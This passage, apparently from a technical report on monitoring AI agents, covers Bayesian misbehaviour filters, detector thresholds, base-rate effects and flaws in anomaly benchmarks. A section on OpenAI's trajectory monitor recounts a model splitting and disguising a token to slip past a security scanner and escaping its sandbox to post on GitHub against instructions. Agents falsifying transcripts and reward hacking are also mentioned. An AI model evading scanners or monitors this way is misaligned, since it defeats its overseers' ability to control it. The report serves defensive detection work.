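Suppose the records agent has a 2% prior probability of misbehaving and doesn't change state. The language model gives a 90% probability of misbehaviour after each of three steps. The posterior is 94% with $\eta$ at 1 and 36% with $\eta$ at 0.5.

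This calculation is correct only if the language model starts from even odds. If its estimate already accounts for misbehaviour being rare, a suspicious step might raise that estimate from 2% to 16%. The filter would treat 16% as evidence of normal behaviour and lower the posterior to 0.4%, because it had applied the prior twice. Rereading the whole trace at every step causes a similar problem, since each answer then repeats the earlier evidence.

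It is safer to ask how probable the action is under each hypothesis. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does this for a word game in which one player, the chameleon, is secretly different from the others. The language model assumes in turn that each player is the chameleon and gives a probability to the clue $o_t$ that the current speaker chose. The evidence for player $z$ over player $z'$ is

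$$\Lambda_t(z,z') = \log \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(o_t \mid z, h_{t-1})}{P_{\text{LM}}(o_t \mid z', h_{t-1})}$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the game so far. For the records agent, one prompt could describe an agent that respects refusals and another an agent that wants the annex by any route. The filter would compare the probabilities that the model gives to the next tool call under each description.

Using a language model to calculate the probability of each step under a hypothesis makes new hypotheses much easier to add, because an operator can write one in a sentence instead of collecting examples. It also handles dependence between steps, because each probability takes account of the earlier steps. But the result depends on how well the language model can imitate a misbehaving agent, and the operator needs access to token probabilities.

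A filter should also not discard a hypothesis too quickly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a language model rates how well each possible animal fits all the answers so far, and the program drops any animal that scores below 0.2. That saves effort in a game, but a monitor that dropped the hypothesis "misbehaving" after a few ordinary steps could miss any misbehaviour that followed.

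### OpenAI's monitor for whole sequences

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company began to monitor whole trajectories. It had given staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. On one task, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner did not detect the complete token.

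Each step could look acceptable by itself, but the model had written in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get round the scanner. A judge with the full transcript would have had a much easier job than the scanner. In another case, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to publish results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack.

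OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Unlike Google's separate analysis, the monitor can interrupt an agent before its next action. It still depends on the user's judgement, and in June OpenAI's own responders had let agents continue after a correct alarm.

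To test the system, OpenAI reran a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It does not report the number of cases, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. It also built new evaluations from incidents it had already seen, so the test is little evidence of how well the system detects unfamiliar misbehaviour.

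OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It published the report on the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, but those agents were running in an evaluation, and the report covers internal use. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

### Setting the judge's threshold on normal traces

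An operator who wants fewer interruptions can choose the threshold from data instead of by trial and error. The method Sadhuka and colleagues used for failed tasks works with any score, including the percentages a judge gives, and setting the threshold requires only normal traces.

The operator first collects normal traces that were not used to design the judge or its prompt. The judge scores each trace as it would in deployment, which may mean scoring it after every step, and the operator records the trace's highest score. The highest score is used because a judge that reads a trace 20 times has 20 chances to raise a false alarm. The operator then sorts these scores and sets the threshold near the top.

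The number of traces determines how near. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future normal traces will cause an alarm, the operator needs at least 59 traces. For a limit of 1%, the minimum is 299, because

$$0.99^{299} < 0.05$$

With 299 traces, the threshold is the highest score, so one strange but harmless trace could raise it so far that the judge flags almost nothing. With 1,000 traces, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, which is less sensitive to a single case. The guarantee holds only if future normal traces come from the same source, so a new judge, prompt or type of task requires a new set of traces.

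This is harder when a judge gives mostly round-number scores. If ten of the 1,000 normal traces share the highest score the judge ever gives, no trace can exceed the threshold. Averaging the judge's scores over several readings of each trace would separate the traces better.

This procedure limits false alarms but doesn't turn a score into a probability of misbehaviour. That would also require the scores of anomalous traces and a base rate. A Bayesian filter could then use the ratio between the two sets of scores as evidence.

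The procedure can also remove the judge's main advantage. If the records agent has always attached bank details to its summaries, a good judge might give every trace a score of 90. An operator who treated those traces as normal would set the threshold at 90 or above, and the judge would stop reporting the habit. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring traces before using them to set the threshold.

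## Why is it hard to tell whether a detector works?

Many published scores for detectors of agent misbehaviour come from test sets in which about half the cases are anomalous. Anomalies may be hundreds of times rarer in deployment, and that difference alone can make most alarms false, even for a detector with an excellent score.

### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Trajectory Guard, Advani's detector of plans that don't fit their task, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91 on 1,000 normal trajectories and 836 altered ones. These figures imply that it flagged about 760 of the altered trajectories and about 50 of the normal ones, a false-positive rate of 5%.

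For a detector with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, precision depends on the base rate $b$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose an operator runs a similar detector, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, on 100,000 trajectories, of which one in 1,000 is anomalous. The detector catches 90 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 4,995 normal trajectories. Its precision is 1.8% and its F1 is about 0.03, compared with 0.92 in Advani's test, even though the detector is no worse.

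For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% while recall stayed at 90%. A stricter threshold usually can't achieve this, because it also lowers recall. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous trajectories follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5% of normal trajectories then catches 91% of anomalies, much like Trajectory Guard. A threshold strict enough for half the alarms to be right catches only 35%. This detector has an AUROC of 0.98 whatever the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

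A test with 1,000 normal trajectories is also too small to confirm such a low false-positive rate. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test would need about 3,300 normal trajectories with no false alarms to show the rate is below 0.09%.

*Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) shows how the base rate of anomalies affects a detector's F1 score on real system logs. Le and Zhang tested five neural-network detectors, including DeepLog, and changed the share of anomalies by removing normal or anomalous cases. When anomalies rose from 1% to 15% of the HDFS data, DeepLog's F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.98, although its recall stayed above 99% and its false-positive rate stayed at 0.6%.

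A bad detector can get a high F1 score if anomalies are common enough. On logs from a supercomputer called Spirit, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.93 in one test while flagging 61% of normal sequences. The published figures imply that about 80% of the test sequences were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every sequence would have scored 0.89. Le and Zhang recommend that researchers also report specificity, the share of normal cases that a detector does not flag.

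### Tests with no normal cases

If a test set contains only anomalies, as Advani's RAS-Eval and Who&When sets do, a detector can get a perfect score by flagging everything.

Detectors sometimes flag everything. *anomaly detection log datasets*, a code repository by Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, includes a detector based on runs of ten consecutive log entries. After training on about 1% of the normal HDFS sessions, it flagged every session in the test, with 100% recall and 3% precision. On a test set containing only failures, it would have scored the same as an ideal detector.

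Two of the language-model judges that Advani tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, had a recall of 1.00 on Who&When, which has no normal trajectories and so cannot be used to measure false alarms. On his other test set, which includes normal trajectories, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of them and DeepSeek about 23%.

Trajectory Guard's recall on these two sets is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The network learned to rebuild trajectories from two other sources, so it might rebuild any trajectory from an unfamiliar system badly, even a normal one. Testing it on normal runs from the same systems would show whether it does.

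### Errors written by a language model

Researchers often create anomalies artificially because real ones are scarce. Advani, for example, prompted GPT-5 to insert steps that were "logically inconsistent with the sequence". But real misconduct can follow a logical sequence, as when the records agent reads a contract and then emails it to a stranger.

Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies written by GPT-5 risks circularity. He used anomalies from the same process to choose the alarm threshold, compare versions of the network and run the main test. He trained Trajectory Guard only on normal trajectories, so it can't have learned GPT-5's style directly, but its threshold may be suited to the kind of errors GPT-5 writes. The risk is greater for a detector that also trains on synthetic errors, as Liu and colleagues' TrajAD did, because it may learn the style of the model that wrote them.

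A control group of harmless edits would help test for this. The same language model could insert one to three sensible steps into normal trajectories, or rewrite their endings without adding an error. If the detector flagged these edited trajectories more often than untouched ones, it would be reacting to the editing or the extra length.

Recorded misbehaviour can also contain misleading clues if the normal cases come from different tasks or models. For the MALT part of RH-Detect, Quan and colleagues paired 286 reward-hacking runs with 286 clean ones, matching task and model where they could. In some other parts of the benchmark, the clean answers come from the same dataset but not the same task, and the researchers say they can't fully rule out differences in style.

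Combining datasets can give a detector another clue. If most of the reward hacking is in one dataset and most of the clean answers are in another, the detector can do well by telling the datasets apart. Quan and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results. Qwen 3.5 Flash's score fell from 0.962 to 0.943 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fell from 0.960 to 0.951, which put Gemini ahead.

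### What counts as one anomaly?

Benchmarks differ in what they label. Liu and colleagues label the first wrong step, while RH-Detect gives one label to a whole response or run. *OOD-RL-Bench* labels every step after a fault begins. Polynomaly labels whole policies, which leaves only 10 to 23 cases per task.

This choice changes the base rate, and with it the score. Engineers labelled individual messages in BGL, a log from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, and researchers usually call a group of messages anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous message. The share of anomalies then depends on the size of the group:

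| Unit in the BGL log | Share that is anomalous |
|---|---:|
| Single message | 7% |
| 100 consecutive messages | 10% |
| One hour | 18% |
| All messages with the same machine identifier | 45% |

A detector's F1 can rise even when its performance gets worse. In Le and Zhang's results for LogAnomaly, a neural network similar to DeepLog, F1 rose from 0.30 with groups of 100 messages to 0.48 with groups of one hour because the base rate was higher in the one-hour groups. Recall fell from 99% to 80%, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 45%.

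If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step and its errors are independent, a trajectory of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. A researcher who scores steps and an operator who reviews trajectories could therefore describe the same detector very differently.

The meaning of a detector's score also depends on how the data was labelled. The labels in RH-Detect come from the original datasets, which used human reviewers, fixed rules or a language-model judge. If a language model supplied the labels, a high score for another language-model judge mainly shows that the two models agree.

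Human labels can also be wrong. Reviewers who checked 500 of Liu and colleagues' samples agreed with about 95% of the recorded labels, but checking an existing label is easier than finding an unknown error. In *AlphaDiana*, two people labelling the errors in agent trajectories disagreed on 13% of the labels. A test that relies on labels with that much disagreement can't show that a detector's false-positive rate is 0.09%.

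### How simple methods matched neural networks

Researchers who work on system logs have had longer to discover such problems. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) examined six public datasets used to test detectors of unusual sequences. They found that most of the anomalies had little to do with the order of events, and that simple methods were enough to achieve high detection rates.

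Their repository gives results for several such methods:

| Method | Log | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag message types absent from the training data | BGL | 99.95% | 0.11% | 0.99 |
| Compare how often each message type occurs | HDFS | 99.0% | 0.25% | 0.96 |
| Look for unfamiliar pairs of consecutive messages | HDFS | 80.4% | 0.24% | 0.85 |
| Flag message types absent from the training data | HDFS | 36.0% | 0.02% | 0.53 |

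Comparing the counts ignores order, yet its F1 on HDFS is 96%, the same as Du and colleagues reported for DeepLog. A separate implementation, *count vector clustering*, did better, with a recall of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.07%. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) describes another comparison in which deep-learning methods did no better than simpler ones.

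Le and Zhang found a fault in how researchers divide the data. If researchers shuffle a log before splitting it, a detector can train on messages written later than the ones it is tested on. With a shuffled BGL log, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.93 and a false-positive rate of 1%. When it trained on the first 80% of the log and was tested on the last 20%, its F1 was 0.43 and its false-positive rate was 56%. DeepLog treats every new type of message as an anomaly, and new types keep appearing as a system changes.

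This also weakens the best result for a simple method. In Landauer and colleagues' BGL test, the training messages were a random sample of all the normal ones, so they probably included message types from every period. Flagging unfamiliar types might work much worse on future messages.

In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that the 575,061 sessions in HDFS contain only 589 different combinations of message counts. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same counts as a session in the training data, so a detector could do well by memorising those counts. The researchers then put all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, so every combination in the test data was new. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest.

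The table shows average precision, an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, for four of the six detectors. All of them learned from labelled examples. Random scores would get roughly 0.1 or less.

| What the detector uses | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new combinations | BGL, random split | BGL, later period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Message counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
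| Message counts, decision trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Message order, recurrent network | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words in the messages, decision trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Logistic regression, which weights the counts and adds them up, was the simplest method and did best on new HDFS combinations. On the later BGL messages, the word-based detector did best. Nearly half of all BGL message types first appeared in the test period, and a new message often contains familiar words. But a detector based on counts beat the word-based one in the earliest of several other test periods.

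These rankings are uncertain, though the fall in every score is much clearer. The HDFS scores varied widely between the five ways of dividing the data. The recurrent network trained for at most five passes with fixed settings, so such networks may be able to score higher than they did in this study.

Agents with fixed workflows, such as those in the TraceAegis benchmark, probably repeat themselves in the same way. If the records agent produces thousands of identical traces, a random split will put copies of most of them in both the training and test sets.

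### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1, as Advani did on a validation set, requires labelled anomalies. An operator with a new agent usually has few or no real ones.

The best threshold also depends on the base rate. For the detector with two bell curves, the threshold with the highest F1 flags about 7% of normal trajectories if half of all trajectories are anomalous. If one in 1,000 is anomalous, a different threshold has the highest F1, and it flags only 0.04% of normal trajectories. An operator who copied the threshold from a balanced test would get far too many false alarms.

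A threshold may not suit new data, even at a similar base rate. Xiao and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data and applied it to HDFS sessions with new combinations of counts. The detector that used words had an average precision of 0.62 on those sessions, but its F1 was only 0.32.

*OOD-RL-Bench* sets thresholds more realistically, using normal runs alone. The drawback is that a threshold set this way can be strict and delay alarms, as PEDM's did.

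### When does the clock start?

An early alarm is only useful if the anomaly triggered it. Le and Zhang found that DeepLog raised its alarms earliest, after an average of 14.3 messages in groups of 100. But they counted from the start of each group, and the first anomalous message could have come later. DeepLog also flagged 47% of normal BGL groups of this size, so some of its early alarms may have been false alarms in groups that contained an anomaly later on.

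*OOD-RL-Bench* measures detection delay from the moment the fault begins, which is a better starting point. But it counts a run with no alarm as the longest possible delay, so an average of 167 steps could mean that a detector always takes 167 steps, or that it responds at once in half the runs and misses the fault in the rest.

A more useful measure would be the share of anomalies caught before any harm occurs, at a fixed false-positive rate.

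### Mistakes in the normal data

Detectors that learn from normal behaviour need training data that are normal. Le and Zhang tested how much mistakes matter by deliberately corrupting their training data. Mislabelling 1% of the HDFS data cut F1 by more than a third for two detectors that learn from labelled examples. The F1 of LogAnomaly, which learns from normal logs alone, fell only from 0.915 to 0.897 when they added anomalies to its training data. HDFS contains so many duplicate sessions that one wrong label can affect many others, so the effect may be smaller on more varied data.

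Hidden anomalies in the test set cause the opposite error, making a good detector look bad. Suppose 0.1% of the supposedly normal trajectories contain unnoticed misbehaviour. A perfect detector would flag them all and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is above the 0.09% in the earlier example.

Huang and colleagues found rule violations in customer-service runs that a benchmark had counted as successful. An apparent false alarm may therefore be correct, so someone should read these alarms before counting them against a detector.

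### New agents and new systems

A detector that works on one agent may fail on another, as Dubey's monitor did when he applied it to a different language model. Xiao and colleagues tested a larger change by training a detector on HDFS and using it on BGL. Its average precision was 0.19, rising to 0.33 when the researchers also used the unlabelled BGL message types to represent the text. Using unlabelled data from the new system is reasonable if an operator would also have it, but researchers have to disclose that they used it because it changes the result so much.

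Further training can also improve one measure of transfer while worsening another. When Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, its average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets improved, but the average surprisal of the correct labels rose from 0.55 to 1.37, which means the model had become much more confident in some of its mistakes. An operator might accept this when only ranking cases for review, but should not accept it when combining the probabilities in a Bayesian filter.

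### Agents that respond to the detector

A live agent can change its behaviour in response to a detector, as the attempts to falsify transcripts during the Hugging Face incident showed. Most benchmarks consist of stored traces, so they can't test how a detector performs when this happens.

Recall can also fall even when agents aren't trying to hide their misbehaviour. Suppose 100 versions of an agent misbehave, the detector catches 90 of them, and the operator withdraws those 90, leaving the ten that the detector missed. If those ten keep behaving the same way, the detector's recall on the versions still in use could be close to zero, even though its measured recall was 90%. Training an agent to avoid alarms would have a similar effect, as Pan and colleagues warned.

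Quan and colleagues don't study agents that try to evade detection, leaving that to future work. They cite two other benchmarks from 2026 that cover evasion, MonitoringBench and SLEIGHT-Bench.

### A more convincing test

A test that dealt with these faults would need several features, and most of them already exist somewhere:

| Requirement | Closest example |
|---|---|
| At least two people label each case independently | *AlphaDiana*, with 42 trajectories |
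| Normal and anomalous runs come from the same tasks and agent | The MALT pairs in RH-Detect, where a match was available |
| A control group shows how scores change without a fault | The fault-free runs in *OOD-RL-Bench* |
| Synthetic errors come with harmless edits by the same model | None of the benchmarks discussed above |
| Test data come from a later period or an unfamiliar source | Xiao and colleagues for time, Quan and colleagues for sources |
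| The threshold comes from normal data and is fixed in advance | *OOD-RL-Bench* |
| Simple methods face the same test | Landauer and colleagues' repository, for system logs |
| Some training data contain known mistakes | Le and Zhang, for system logs |
| Delay starts at the first wrong step | *OOD-RL-Bench*, for faults in the environment |
| Agents try to avoid detection | MonitoringBench and SLEIGHT-Bench |

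*OOD-RL-Bench* meets several of these requirements, but its tests never change the agent's policy. RH-Detect covers behaviour closer to that of language-model agents, but it doesn't measure detection delay and covers only one kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking.

For the records agent, the simple methods could include flagging unfamiliar tools, counting calls and measuring the length of each trace. A complicated detector that can't beat them isn't worth using. The comparison should also include a detector that flags everything, because it shows how much of a score comes from the base rate.

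The test set can have a different base rate from deployment. A researcher can measure recall on a few hundred anomalies and the false-positive rate on a much larger set of normal traces, then use the formula above to calculate precision at any base rate. The set of normal traces must be large because even 10,000 can leave precision uncertain. If a detector flags nine of 10,000 normal traces, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.17%. With a recall of 90% and one anomaly per 1,000 traces, its precision could be anywhere from 34% to 69%.

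Xiao and colleagues also report precision and recall for a reviewer who reads only the highest-scoring 1% or 5% of cases. This matches how operators work, but the number of reviews has to suit the base rate. If one trace in 1,000 is anomalous and the reviewer reads the top 1%, at least nine in ten of the traces they read will be normal, even with a perfect detector.

The last stage would be a trial on live traffic, with the detector running silently at first. Reading every alarm gives the precision. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the anomalies that caused no alarm. In the example with 100,000 trajectories, the detector missed ten anomalies and left almost 95,000 trajectories unflagged. A person who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. The operator would need to plant test cases in the live traffic, such as a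 decoy contract that the records agent has no reason to open, and count how many the detector catches. This would measure recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant.
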